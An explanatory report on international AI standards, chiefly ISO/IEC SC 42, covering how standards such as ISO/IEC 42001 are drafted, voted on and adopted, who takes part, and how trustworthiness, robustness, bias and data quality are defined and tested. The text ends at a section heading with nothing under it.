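# International standards for AI management and trustworthiness, and their relation to national AI institutes

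## What a standard is, and which bodies are involved

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which specialists from many countries agree on a shared vocabulary, describe good practice and sometimes set requirements that an outside auditor can check. Most of the widely cited ones come from a joint committee of two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. Since 2023, several governments have also set up national AI institutes, which test advanced AI models and publish advice on how to test them. Standards and institutes address much the same question of how people outside a company can tell whether its AI deserves trust. They operate under different rules and are run by different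 people, and it is still unclear how well their work fits together.

### Standards, laws, frameworks and best practice

A standard is a document that sets out requirements, guidance or definitions for common use, and on which the members of a recognised body have reached consensus. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract obliges them to. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, describes the content of a standard as "requirements, guidelines, or characteristics of a product, service, process, or system". The same text in a company's staff handbook would be company policy, because a standard must also come from a body with published rules that gathers views from many parties and works until they broadly agree.

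Unlike a standard, a law is passed by a legislature, binds everyone it covers, and carries penalties for breaking it. Lawmakers can point to a standard as a way of meeting a legal duty, as the EU does for its AI Act, but the standard itself cannot add legal duties. Even ICC, which represents business and argues for "market-driven" standards, accepts that standards are "not a substitute for the role of governments".

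Government frameworks are harder to tell apart from standards, because they are often voluntary and can read almost identically. The usual example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST consulted widely but wrote the text itself, and it can revise or withdraw the framework without asking another country. No single government can do that with an ISO standard. Governments also adopt principles together, such as the OECD's AI Principles of 2019. All 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adhere to them, as do the EU and nine other countries. The principles are broad political commitments and contain little that an engineer could test.

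Best-practice documents need no procedure. A company, trade group or public agency writes down what has worked and publishes it. This is quick, and ICC thinks it is a better way to produce detailed how-to guides than the formal process. But readers have only the author's reputation as a reason to trust the document.

Texts do move between these categories. In April 2026 two Singaporean agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, announced that they had proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). It builds on testing guides that Singapore had written for domestic use. Singapore could word those guides as it liked, but it now has to persuade other countries to accept the international text. The phrase "new international standard" in the press release is premature. A document can have an ISO/IEC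 number before anyone has approved its text, and in mid-2026 ISO's catalogue still listed this one at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project.

### "Shall", "should" and definitions

In a standard, the force of a sentence depends on its verb. A drafting guide for ISO committees, which ANSI (the American National Standards Institute) distributes, reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission, and uses the present tense for information.

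The engineers' association IEEE has a similar rule for "shall". IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* describes such requirements as "strictly to be followed in order to conform to the standard". Because the standard is voluntary, an organisation can ignore these requirements unless it claims to conform, in which case it must meet them all.

"Should" is weaker than "shall". Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules (2004), it marks one option as particularly suitable without excluding others, or a course of action as "preferred but not necessarily required". Committees do not always choose between the two verbs carefully. KAN (2015), the German commission for occupational safety in standards, warned that a careless choice gives users unintended room for interpretation.

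Only a standard that contains requirements can serve as the basis for certification, which is an independent body's written statement that an organisation's management system meets a standard. Suppose a standard contains the sentence "The organisation shall keep a record of the known limitations of each AI system." If an auditor finds no record for one system, the organisation has failed that requirement, and the auditor can ask for a correction. If "shall" were changed to "should", the organisation could consider keeping records, decide against it, and still be consistent with the text, so the auditor would have nothing to report. A certificate against a document made up of such sentences would be meaningless, because no organisation could fail. Definitions cannot serve as a basis for certification either. An organisation can use the term "AI system" as a standard defines it, but the definition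 contains nothing to comply with.

Guidance can still become binding through a contract. A hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, might require the supplier to follow a named guidance document. The supplier is then legally obliged to the hospital to follow it, but the document remains guidance for everyone else. A requirements standard usually also contains some recommendations and explanatory notes, but a certificate covers only the requirements, which are worded with "shall".

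A document's type is a poor guide to whether it sets requirements. ISO/IEC (2021) distinguish International Standards, Technical Specifications, Publicly Available Specifications, Technical Reports and Guides. Technical Reports contain only information, but an International Standard may consist entirely of guidance, as the one on AI risk management does, and a Technical Specification may contain many requirements. Titles are more helpful. A three-part specification on AI in safety functions, now in draft, has parts called "Requirements", "Guidance" and "Examples of application". Of the 43 published AI documents in ISO's catalogue in mid-2026, eight have "overview" in the title and another four have "guidance". Much of what people loosely call "the ISO standards for AI" is therefore information or guidance, which may be useful but which a company cannot be certified against.

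### ISO, IEC, ITU and IEEE

ISO, founded in 1947, is a non-governmental organisation with more than 170 members, one per country. IEC, founded in 1906, covers electrical and electronic technology, and its members are national committees. Computing did not fit clearly within either body's scope, so in 1987 they formed a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. For years its committees worked from a common rulebook plus separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced a single edition to replace all of these, effective 5 October 2026.

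The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states, represented by their governments, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). A ministry can therefore speak for its country directly in ITU, whereas a country's seat in ISO belongs to its standards body, which may be a private association. ITU calls its standards "Recommendations", which can cause confusion because "recommendation" has a different meaning in ISO texts.

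IEEE is a professional association whose standards arm works through individual experts and companies, not countries. Its AI standards committee runs its own projects, including a guide to splitting machine-learning tasks between cloud computers and devices closer to the user.

### SC 42, the committee for AI

The ISO and IEC standards on AI come from subcommittee 42 of their joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Accounts date its creation to either 2017, the year ISO gives, or 2018, and both are defensible. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee resolved to create it at a meeting in Vladivostok, and the management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its response to comments from ISO's board included adding societal concerns to its programme. Final approval followed in May.

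ANSI provides the secretariat, which runs the committee's business, and the chair is an American, Wael Diab, whose term lasts until the end of 2027. SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, which must vote, and 16 observing members, which may follow the work and comment. The committee had published six documents. By September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, more than 800 experts and 40 publications, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). ISO's catalogue for mid-2026 has 43 published documents and 49 in preparation, although some of the 49 revise or amend documents already on the list. More than 35 national bodies were expected at the committee's meeting in Singapore in April 2026.

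Five working groups do the drafting:

- WG 1 handles foundations, including terminology and the management system standard.
- WG 2 handles data.
- WG 3 handles trustworthiness, roughly the question of whether a system can be shown to meet people's expectations.
- WG 4 handles use cases and applications.
- WG 5 handles computational methods.

SC 42 has six further groups that it shares with other committees, on software testing, health informatics, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance. It now has more joint groups than ordinary ones because its remit is to write general texts and advise committees that specialise in areas such as hospitals or banks. Those committees then have to fit AI into their own rules.

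The people who lead these groups hold their posts through a national body, whoever employs them. David Filip, who convenes the trustworthiness group, is listed among the committee's officers under Ireland's standards body. At an April 2026 event in Singapore, described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026), his affiliation was Huawei's research centre in Ireland. This is normal in standards work, and it means that a listing under "Ireland" or "Canada" is weak evidence of the Irish or Canadian government's views.

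### National standards bodies and national AI institutes

Two kinds of national institution now work on AI, and their names are easy to confuse. A national standards body represents its country in ISO or IEC. It forms a domestic committee of interested people, sends experts to the working groups, casts the country's vote and usually publishes the finished text as a national document. BSI, the British body, lists ISO/IEC reports on synthetic data and benchmarking among its own projects, with a British prefix added to the same numbers. A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on them. Many of these institutes belong to an international network for comparing methods, which is separate from ISO and IEC.

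Britain's national standards body is separate from its AI institute. BSI is a company with a royal charter, while the UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. The institute has no vote on ISO drafts, and BSI's seat in ISO does not give it access to unreleased models. South Korea has a similar division between its standards agency, KATS, and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Institute staff can take part in standards work, either as experts sent by the national standards body or as guests. Joon Ho Kwak of the Korean institute spoke at the Singapore event, held the same week as SC 42's meeting.

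Readers most often confuse the US bodies. ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, is the American member of ISO and holds the vote. NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, have no vote, despite having "standards" in their names. NIST is a federal agency within the Department of Commerce that works mainly on measurement. Since its founding as the National Bureau of Standards, it has maintained "standards" in the older sense of reference quantities, such as the kilogram, and done technical work for industry. CAISI tests advanced models and was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

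NIST is formally separate from the standards bodies, but its staff take part in their work. NIST scientists regularly join the American delegation. One of them, Wo Chang, used to convene SC 42's working group on data, and the list of officers records the post under ANSI. ICC's description of NIST as "developing standards" is fair if it means that NIST staff help write them, but misleading if it means that NIST issues them. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a news item, reports the founding of the institutes' network under an American chair and then discusses SC 42, which also has an American chair, so a hurried reader could confuse the two.

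China's national body, SAC, is by contrast part of the state and belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation. In November 2026 an official of that regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational and common standards and 49 for particular sectors. SC 42 had published only 43 documents a few months earlier, so the total presumably includes drafts, standards from other bodies such as ITU, or both. Being a state body gives SAC no extra weight in SC 42, where it has one vote, as does ANSI.

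### The main documents

Five SC 42 documents come up often. ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the vocabulary that other standards can build on, as NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* notes. It dates from 2022, and an amendment to cover generative AI was still in draft in mid-2026. Two of the five contain requirements suitable for formal assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firms that audit and certify them.

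| Document | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Definitions | Common AI concepts and terms |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Guidance | Managing risks from AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements | Running an AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Guidance | Assessing an AI system's effects on people and society |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Requirements | Competence and conduct of bodies that certify against 42001 |

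## Consensus: how an international AI standard is written and who takes part

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, took 38 months to write. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020, and ISO and IEC published the text as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) on 18 December 2023. It followed the normal process for an international standard, in which a small group of experts writes a draft, a committee comments on it, and then countries vote. The table uses the periods in the new common rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), but some of these periods were longer while ISO/IEC 42001 was in progress.

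| Stage | Text | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members of the committee vote | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group write | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Participating and observing members comment | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (a "DIS" in ISO) | All national bodies may vote | 12 weeks |
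| Approval | Final draft ("FDIS") | All national bodies may vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The ISO and IEC offices correct errors and publish | 6 weeks |
| Review | Published standard | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws it | Within 5 years for a first edition |

### The making of ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 first did a year of preliminary work. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee set up an advisory group on the idea at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019 and approved a study justifying it in April 2020. Under the current rules, a proposal becomes a project if two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour commit experts. A proposal therefore fails if many countries support it but too few will help write the standard.

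SC 42's working group on foundations drafted ISO/IEC 42001, with a Canadian convenor and a Canadian editor. Countries nominate the experts in a working group, but the experts act in a personal capacity and can disagree with the body that sent them. They work on the text until they broadly agree, and it then goes to the member countries as a committee draft. Members comment on particular clauses, and the committee has to respond to every comment. There can be several rounds. ISO/IEC 42001 had reached the committee draft stage by September 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021).

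The enquiry draft was ready about a year later. BSI issued it for comment in Britain on 14 November 2022 as *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022), and AI Standards Hub, a British information service, invited responses until 10 January 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks into that period, when SC 42 had been working on the idea for three years.

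Dealing with the comments took much of 2023. Countries voted on ISO/IEC's final draft from 6 October to 1 December. At that stage they can only accept or reject the text, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review.

Voting accounts for little of the total time. After a project is approved, one round each of committee comments, enquiry voting and final voting takes 26 weeks at today's default lengths. Drafting, negotiating and preparing texts took well over two of the three years, so shorter ballots alone would not make standards like this one much faster to produce.

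### Consensus and the two voting thresholds

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires an effort to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Up to the enquiry stage, the committee's chair judges whether the members have reached consensus, in consultation with the committee manager. The definition gives the chair a lot of discretion. If a consumer federation objects at three successive meetings to a clause on what users must be told, its opposition is plainly sustained, but the committee's leaders decide whether the federation is an "important part" of the interests concerned. If they think it is, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if they fail, they can record it and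 carry on. The federation can appeal but cannot veto the decision.

At the enquiry and approval stages, arithmetic replaces this judgement. A draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of countries outside the committee, are negative.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

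If 28 participating members vote on a draft, 20 for and 8 against, and no other country votes, the draft has 71% support, which meets the two-thirds requirement. It still fails, because 29% of the votes are negative and the limit is a quarter. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs the support of at least three-quarters of them. This draft would pass if four countries outside the committee also voted for it, because 8 negative votes out of 32 is exactly a quarter. It would also pass if two of the opponents abstained, leaving 6 negative votes out of 26, or 23%, but not if only one did.

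The two-thirds test stops other countries from overruling the participating members that did the work. If participating members split 18 to 10, only 64% of them support the draft, so it fails however many other countries vote for it.

Votes from national bodies outside the participating membership can matter in practice. ISO/IEC DIS 29500, the draft standard for Microsoft's Office Open XML document format, failed its first ballot in September 2007. National bodies then met to discuss the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that on the second count, 75% of participating members were in favour and 14% of all national bodies were against. Opposition was evidently concentrated among the participating members, and the votes of the other national bodies lowered the overall share against.

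### How a country forms its position

A national standards body usually casts its country's single vote on the advice of a mirror committee, a domestic committee that follows the work of one international committee. The mirror committees for SC 42 include ART/1 in Britain, IT-043 in Australia and LITD 30 in India.

When an enquiry draft arrives, the national body makes it available to interested people in its country. According to ISO, their comments form the basis of the country's vote. The mirror committee sorts through the comments, settles disagreements where it can, and sends a national position to Geneva. ISO/IEC encourage a country to abstain if its experts cannot agree. They also forbid conditional approval, so a country that would accept a draft only if clause 6 changed has to vote against it and explain why.

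Someone outside the system therefore has to persuade two groups. A British charity that objects to a clause must first convince ART/1 to adopt its comment as a British one. The international working group then considers that comment alongside those from other countries, and must respond to it but does not have to accept it. The charity can do this without travelling, but it needs someone who can read a technical draft and propose replacement wording.

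### Identical adoption

A national body that republishes an international standard as an identical adoption keeps the technical text unchanged and adds only a national cover, a prefix and sometimes a foreword. ISO/IEC 42001 became an Australian standard in February 2024, two months after publication, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025). India adopted it in July as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

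Europe took longer to adopt the standard. The enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology*, the proposed European version, began only on 20 November 2025, and the standard became EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Members of the European standards bodies must publish European standards nationally, so Slovenia's institute, SIST, issued *Information technology* (2026) in May. BSI was already selling the 2023 text and had to publish it again. BSI tells customers in its notes on *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) that there are no technical differences between the two versions, and it offers to consider refunds for anyone who bought the same standard twice by mistake.

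A company that meets the 2023 text therefore also meets the Australian, Indian and European versions. Adoption does not make the standard compulsory in any of these places, and the European prefix alone does not give it legal force under the EU's AI Act.

### Who is in the room

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) lists 35 participating countries, of which 18 were in western Europe or were EU members elsewhere, such as Cyprus. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Uganda were the only African participants. None was in Latin America, though Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were observers. Membership has since grown, and by 2024 more than a third of the national bodies taking part came from developing countries, according to the subcommittee's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

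Who edits the drafts is a better measure of influence than membership. The 2022 plan names editors from only 13 countries for 29 projects. Japan and China each had an editor on five projects, South Korea and the UK on four, and Germany and India on three. The United States, which provided the chair and the secretariat, shared the editorship of one. No African country had an editor. Kenya and Japan had equal votes on a finished draft, but Japan had far more say over what the drafts contained.

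Companies' influence is harder to establish. SC 42's lists give each expert's national body but not their employer, so they do not show how many of its 800 or more experts work for firms that sell AI. But companies have an advantage because ISO and IEC do not pay experts, and a firm can treat the work as part of an employee's job. A multinational can also join mirror committees in a dozen countries, while a national charity can usually join only one.

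Following a standard through its development takes time and money. Someone who followed ISO/IEC 42001 from approval to publication would have had six full committee meetings to attend, with working group calls in between. Four of the meetings were online because of the pandemic and lasted one to two weeks each, and the other two were in Berlin and Vienna. Even reading a draft can cost money. ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities*, which is still in its enquiry phase. SC 42 has recognized that prices are a problem, and in 2023 it supported a request to make its vocabulary standard free.

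Organisations that do not represent a country can apply for liaison status. Category A liaisons, which have the fullest rights, can attend committee meetings, nominate experts, comment and propose new work, but cannot vote. SC 42's liaisons in 2021 included the European Trade Union Confederation, Consumers International and Small Business Standards. To qualify, an organisation must be a non-profit with members worldwide or across a broad region. This rule favours federations and excludes most single-country groups, which have to take part through their national body.

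In 2021 SC 42 listed the need to engage more consumers and academics as a challenge. A year later its business plan listed this among the challenges "successfully resolved", citing workshops, keynote speeches and outreach. That seems generous, because a workshop may bring in ideas but does not put a consumer advocate in the working group where experts choose the wording. The same plan also describes widening participation as more than a one-time issue.

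### China and what it means to lead a standard

China says it has led 78 international AI standards. The 29 foundational and common ones are on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and came through 15 Chinese technical bodies. Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a Chinese report on the same press conference, describes a shift from "active participation" to "leading".

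Fu's examples help explain how the total can exceed SC 42's whole published catalogue. One is a smart-city standard that has only reached formal project approval, and others concern logistics and water, which other committees handle. The strongest example is ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on processes for data quality, which had a Chinese editor in SC 42. Fu reports that EU bodies have started using it as a technical reference for assessing compliance, but does not name the bodies.

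The Directives don't define "leading" a project, but the term usually means that a country proposed the project or supplied its project leader or editor. This gives the country an advantage. The proposer normally supplies the first draft or an outline, which can start from practices its own companies already follow, and later contributors have to argue for changes to it. The project leader runs the discussions and knows early how the text is likely to develop.

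But the project leader has to act in "a purely international capacity", and the editor follows the working group's instructions. Extending the project's scope takes a two-thirds vote. China still has one vote on the result, and ISO and IEC own the copyright. The chair has more influence over a single decision than the project leader or editor, because the chair judges whether there is consensus. SC 42's chair has been an American since 2018, though the chair has no vote and must also set national positions aside.

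China's market regulator said in November 2026 that China and several other countries had developed a guideline on addressing generative AI risks, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. It called the guideline the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. The guideline is very probably ISO/IEC TS 25568, whose title matches. The proposal form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), was balloted from October 2024 to January 2025. It lists SC 42 itself as the proposer, not China. The link to China is the proposed project leader, who had an Alibaba email address.

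Besides deepfakes, the form lists risks including help with making weapons or malware, false outputs, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and attacks through prompts. The proposed standard would also specify which parties should deal with which risks, from model developers to the businesses that build on their models. The project went to SC 42's trustworthiness group, where a Chinese expert may lead the drafting, but the text needs the agreement of experts from many countries and then a two-thirds vote.

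### Too slow for AI, and too expensive?

The same proposal is some of the best evidence for the complaint that consensus is too slow for AI. Its drafters noted in October 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001, then ten months old, had no controls specific to the risks of generative AI. They planned to publish their own guidance in January 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release, which is enough time for AI companies to bring out several generations of models.

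The slow process is easier to defend for management standards than for detailed testing methods. A requirement to assess an AI system's effects before release, and to keep a record of the assessment, applies to a 2026 model about as well as to a 2020 one, but a test for whether a model can help an attacker write malware could be out of date within months. ISO/IEC also defend the process more generally, arguing that a standard will be widely used only if significant disagreements have been worked through first, which takes time.

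The standards bodies also set deadlines. They automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 would only just have met the 36-month limit. A chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication.

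Committees can choose quicker types of document as well:

- A Technical Specification skips the enquiry stage and needs an eight-week ballot with a two-thirds majority of participating members.
- A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. It expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.
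- A Technical Report also needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot.

A Publicly Available Specification can even be an existing text from an outside organisation, and a national AI institute might one day supply one. These routes could save a year or more, but countries outside the committee lose their vote. Competing specifications on the same subject may also coexist, which makes it harder for a company to know which to follow.

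Review is meant to keep a published standard current. Each document now carries a "stability date", the year until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years after publication, which would mean a review of ISO/IEC 42001 by the end of 2028. The committee can start a revision or a shorter amendment sooner. If it confirms the text unchanged, the next date can be up to 12 years away, which seems too long for an AI standard.

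The standards bodies have taken several steps to make meetings cheaper to attend. Hosts may not charge participants a fee, face-to-face meetings should offer remote access, and organisers should avoid online sessions between midnight and five in the morning local time. These measures do little about the larger expense, which is a qualified person's time over three years.

Making the process faster also tends to make it less accessible. A shorter comment period suits a company with a standards department better than a trade union that has to consult its members, and the documents produced fastest are those that the fewest countries vote on. Complaints about both speed and access have arisen in Europe, where JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards, has taken fast-track measures and the European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry.

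## Trustworthiness: what the standards mean by the word

ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, an advisory group arrived at this wording by looking for what experts' contributions had in common. The group meant it for information technology in general. SC 42 applied it to AI in a 2020 technical report, TR 24028, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The committee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has the same definition.

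### Whose expectations, and what counts as verified

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, can be affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. For software that reads X-rays, the stakeholders include the hospital, its doctors, and patients who do not know that the hospital uses AI. ISO/IEC chose this broad meaning on purpose. TR 24028 notes that some stakeholders may not know that a system exists or what it can do.

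Under the notes in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022), "verifiable" includes being measurable and demonstrable through objective evidence, so a developer's assurance is not enough. The standards also distinguish verification, which confirms that a system meets its specification, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. For example, X-ray software that finds 95% of fractures in adults, as its specification requires, would pass verification but could fail validation for use in a children's hospital.

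The definition leaves the properties open because expectations vary with the product and the setting. People mainly expect a fraud filter to be available and secure, while job applicants expect a recruitment tool to treat them fairly. ISO/IEC TR 24028 gives 12 examples of characteristics, and ISO/IEC TS 5723 gives 15, adding accuracy, controllability and robustness. The words "for instance" introduce both lists, so neither is complete. A single score would also hide too much, since a system with excellent reliability and poor privacy could score the same as one with poor reliability and excellent privacy.

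### Trust, safety, quality and legal compliance

ISO/IEC define trust as the degree of confidence a user or other stakeholder has that a system will behave as intended. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers fluently, or distrust one that has passed every test. ISO/IEC TR 24028 also warns against too much trust, because very reliable systems can lead people to rely on them in situations the systems were not built for. It cites aviation as an example.

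Safety is one component of trustworthiness. The same report uses the word to mean freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. The report's formal definition of harm covers people's health, property and the environment. A recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants might therefore count as safe, even though few of those applicants would consider it trustworthy. A later clause makes this less clear by including harm to "social and cultural environments".

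Quality is the degree to which a system fulfils requirements that somebody has stated or at least recognised. Suppose a translation service meets every accuracy target in its contract but keeps copies of its customers' confidential documents. If the contract doesn't mention storage, the service has met its requirements but not its customers' expectations.

Trustworthiness also differs from legal compliance. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022) warns in its front matter that compliance with the standard gives no immunity from legal obligations. A system can also comply with a country's weak privacy law and still fail to meet the expectations of nearly everyone whose data it uses. The European Commission's expert group on AI requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, according to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Lawfulness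 and ethics are not on the ISO/IEC lists, but they matter indirectly because regulators and the public are stakeholders.

### The main properties

Most of the meanings below come from ISO/IEC 22989, and those of privacy and security come from TR 24028. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page for the trustworthiness group of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, lists the ISO/IEC 22989 definitions beside those of related documents.

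| Property | Meaning | How X-ray software could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It behaves consistently and as intended | It reads the same image differently on different days |
| Robustness | It keeps its level of performance under any circumstances | Its accuracy collapses on images from an older scanner |
| Transparency | Stakeholders can get appropriate information about it | The vendor hides the fact that it trained the software only on adults |
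| Explainability | People can understand the main factors behind a result | It reports "high risk" without a reason |
| Fairness | No formal definition; ISO/IEC define bias instead | It misses more fractures in women than in men |
| Privacy | Nobody intrudes on a person's life through undue or illegal use of their data | The vendor reuses patients' images without permission |
| Security | People and systems can reach only the data they have authority to see | An outsider logs in and copies the scans |
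| Controllability | A person or another outside agent can intervene in its operation | Staff cannot stop it from sending out results |

Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse. A vendor could publish its software's training data, error rates and design choices, and a doctor might still be unable to tell why the software flagged a particular image. According to a note in ISO/IEC 22989, an explanation should answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course, so it doesn't have to show that the result was correct.

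### Testing robustness: the ISO/IEC 24029 series

No system can meet the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of robustness if it is taken literally, because none performs equally well under "any circumstances". TS 5723 uses "a variety of circumstances" instead. With either wording, a tester has to decide which circumstances to include. The 24029 series helps with this for neural networks, and Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview of the available methods and metrics.

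Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a property. Its introduction gives the example of checking whether a network that labels a picture "car" would still do so if someone altered any one pixel. An analyst describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement that the label must stay the same, and runs a program that tries to prove the requirement holds. The program may find a proof, find a counterexample, or reach no conclusion.

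Ordinary testing can't provide this kind of certainty. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible images has more than 72,000 digits. Testers can try only a tiny sample, whereas a proof covers every case within its stated limits. But those limits can be narrow. For example, a proof about single pixels doesn't cover fog or a dirty lens. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks.

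Part 3 deals with statistical testing and is still a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025). Under the draft, developers would have to:

- specify the disturbances that the system should withstand, and how they will measure its response;
- set thresholds and justify them in writing;
- test each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations;
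- repeat the tests during use, at intervals that depend on the risk.

The draft distinguishes disturbances within the system's intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is a disturbance within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Developers may still want to test the system on Austrian speakers, so that users know what to expect.

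Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of words right in a quiet room and 88% with other people talking in the background, a drop of 7 percentage points. The system passes if the developer set a limit of 10 points and fails if the limit was 5. The draft sets no universal limit. An auditor could check that the developer chose a limit, gave reasons for it and tested against it, and could question weak reasons.

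### Testing bias and data quality

SC 42 and related committees have used "bias" in at least three ways. TR 24028 used it to mean favouritism, which implies that something is wrong. In TR 24027 (2021), the committee changed this to a "systematic difference in treatment" of objects, people or groups, and ISO/IEC 22989 has the same wording. Under this neutral definition, X-ray software is biased if it handles infants differently from adults, even though it should. A separate ISO/IEC report on software testing treats bias as a measurable distance between a model's prediction and the desired fair prediction. This definition depends on knowing what the fair prediction would have been, although it sounds the most testable of the three.

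TR 24027 describes sources of bias and ways to measure it across groups. One measure is demographic parity, under which the system gives a favourable result to the same share of each group. Another is equalised odds, under which it makes each type of error at the same rate in each group. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias at different stages, such as rebalancing the training data or adjusting a model's outputs. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. Neither document sets how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

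An older software standard, ISO/IEC 25012, defines data quality by 15 characteristics, such as accuracy and completeness. SC 42 found this model inadequate for AI, noting in TR 24028 that it omitted bias in the data used to develop a system. The ISO/IEC 5259 series now fills much of this gap. Part 2 adds characteristics such as balance and representativeness, and ways to measure them. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and part 4, which has a Chinese editor, describes the processes.

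Completeness is the simplest measure to illustrate. If a bank has 10,000 past loan records and 9,600 include the borrower's income, the income field is 96% complete. Whether that is enough depends on the use and on whose income is missing. If most of the 400 gaps belong to self-employed people, a model trained on these records may make poor predictions about self-employed applicants, even though the field is 96% complete.

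| Document | What it provides | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness methods and metrics | None |
| 24029-2 | Methods for proving robustness | None; the user chooses what to prove |
| 24029-3 (draft) | Statistical tests of robustness | The user must set and justify one |
| TR 24027 | Sources and measures of bias | None |
| TS 12791 | Techniques for treating unwanted bias | None |
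| 5259-2 | Measures of data quality | None |
| 5259-3 | Requirements for managing data quality | None; the organisation sets its own targets |

The standards reasonably leave the numbers out, because a speech recogniser in a toy can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in one that transcribes emergency calls. But for activities that normally need a licence, such as driving or medicine, ISO/IEC TR 24028 proposes choosing a number by comparing the system with people who do the same task and requiring it to be no worse.

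### NIST's list, and words with two meanings

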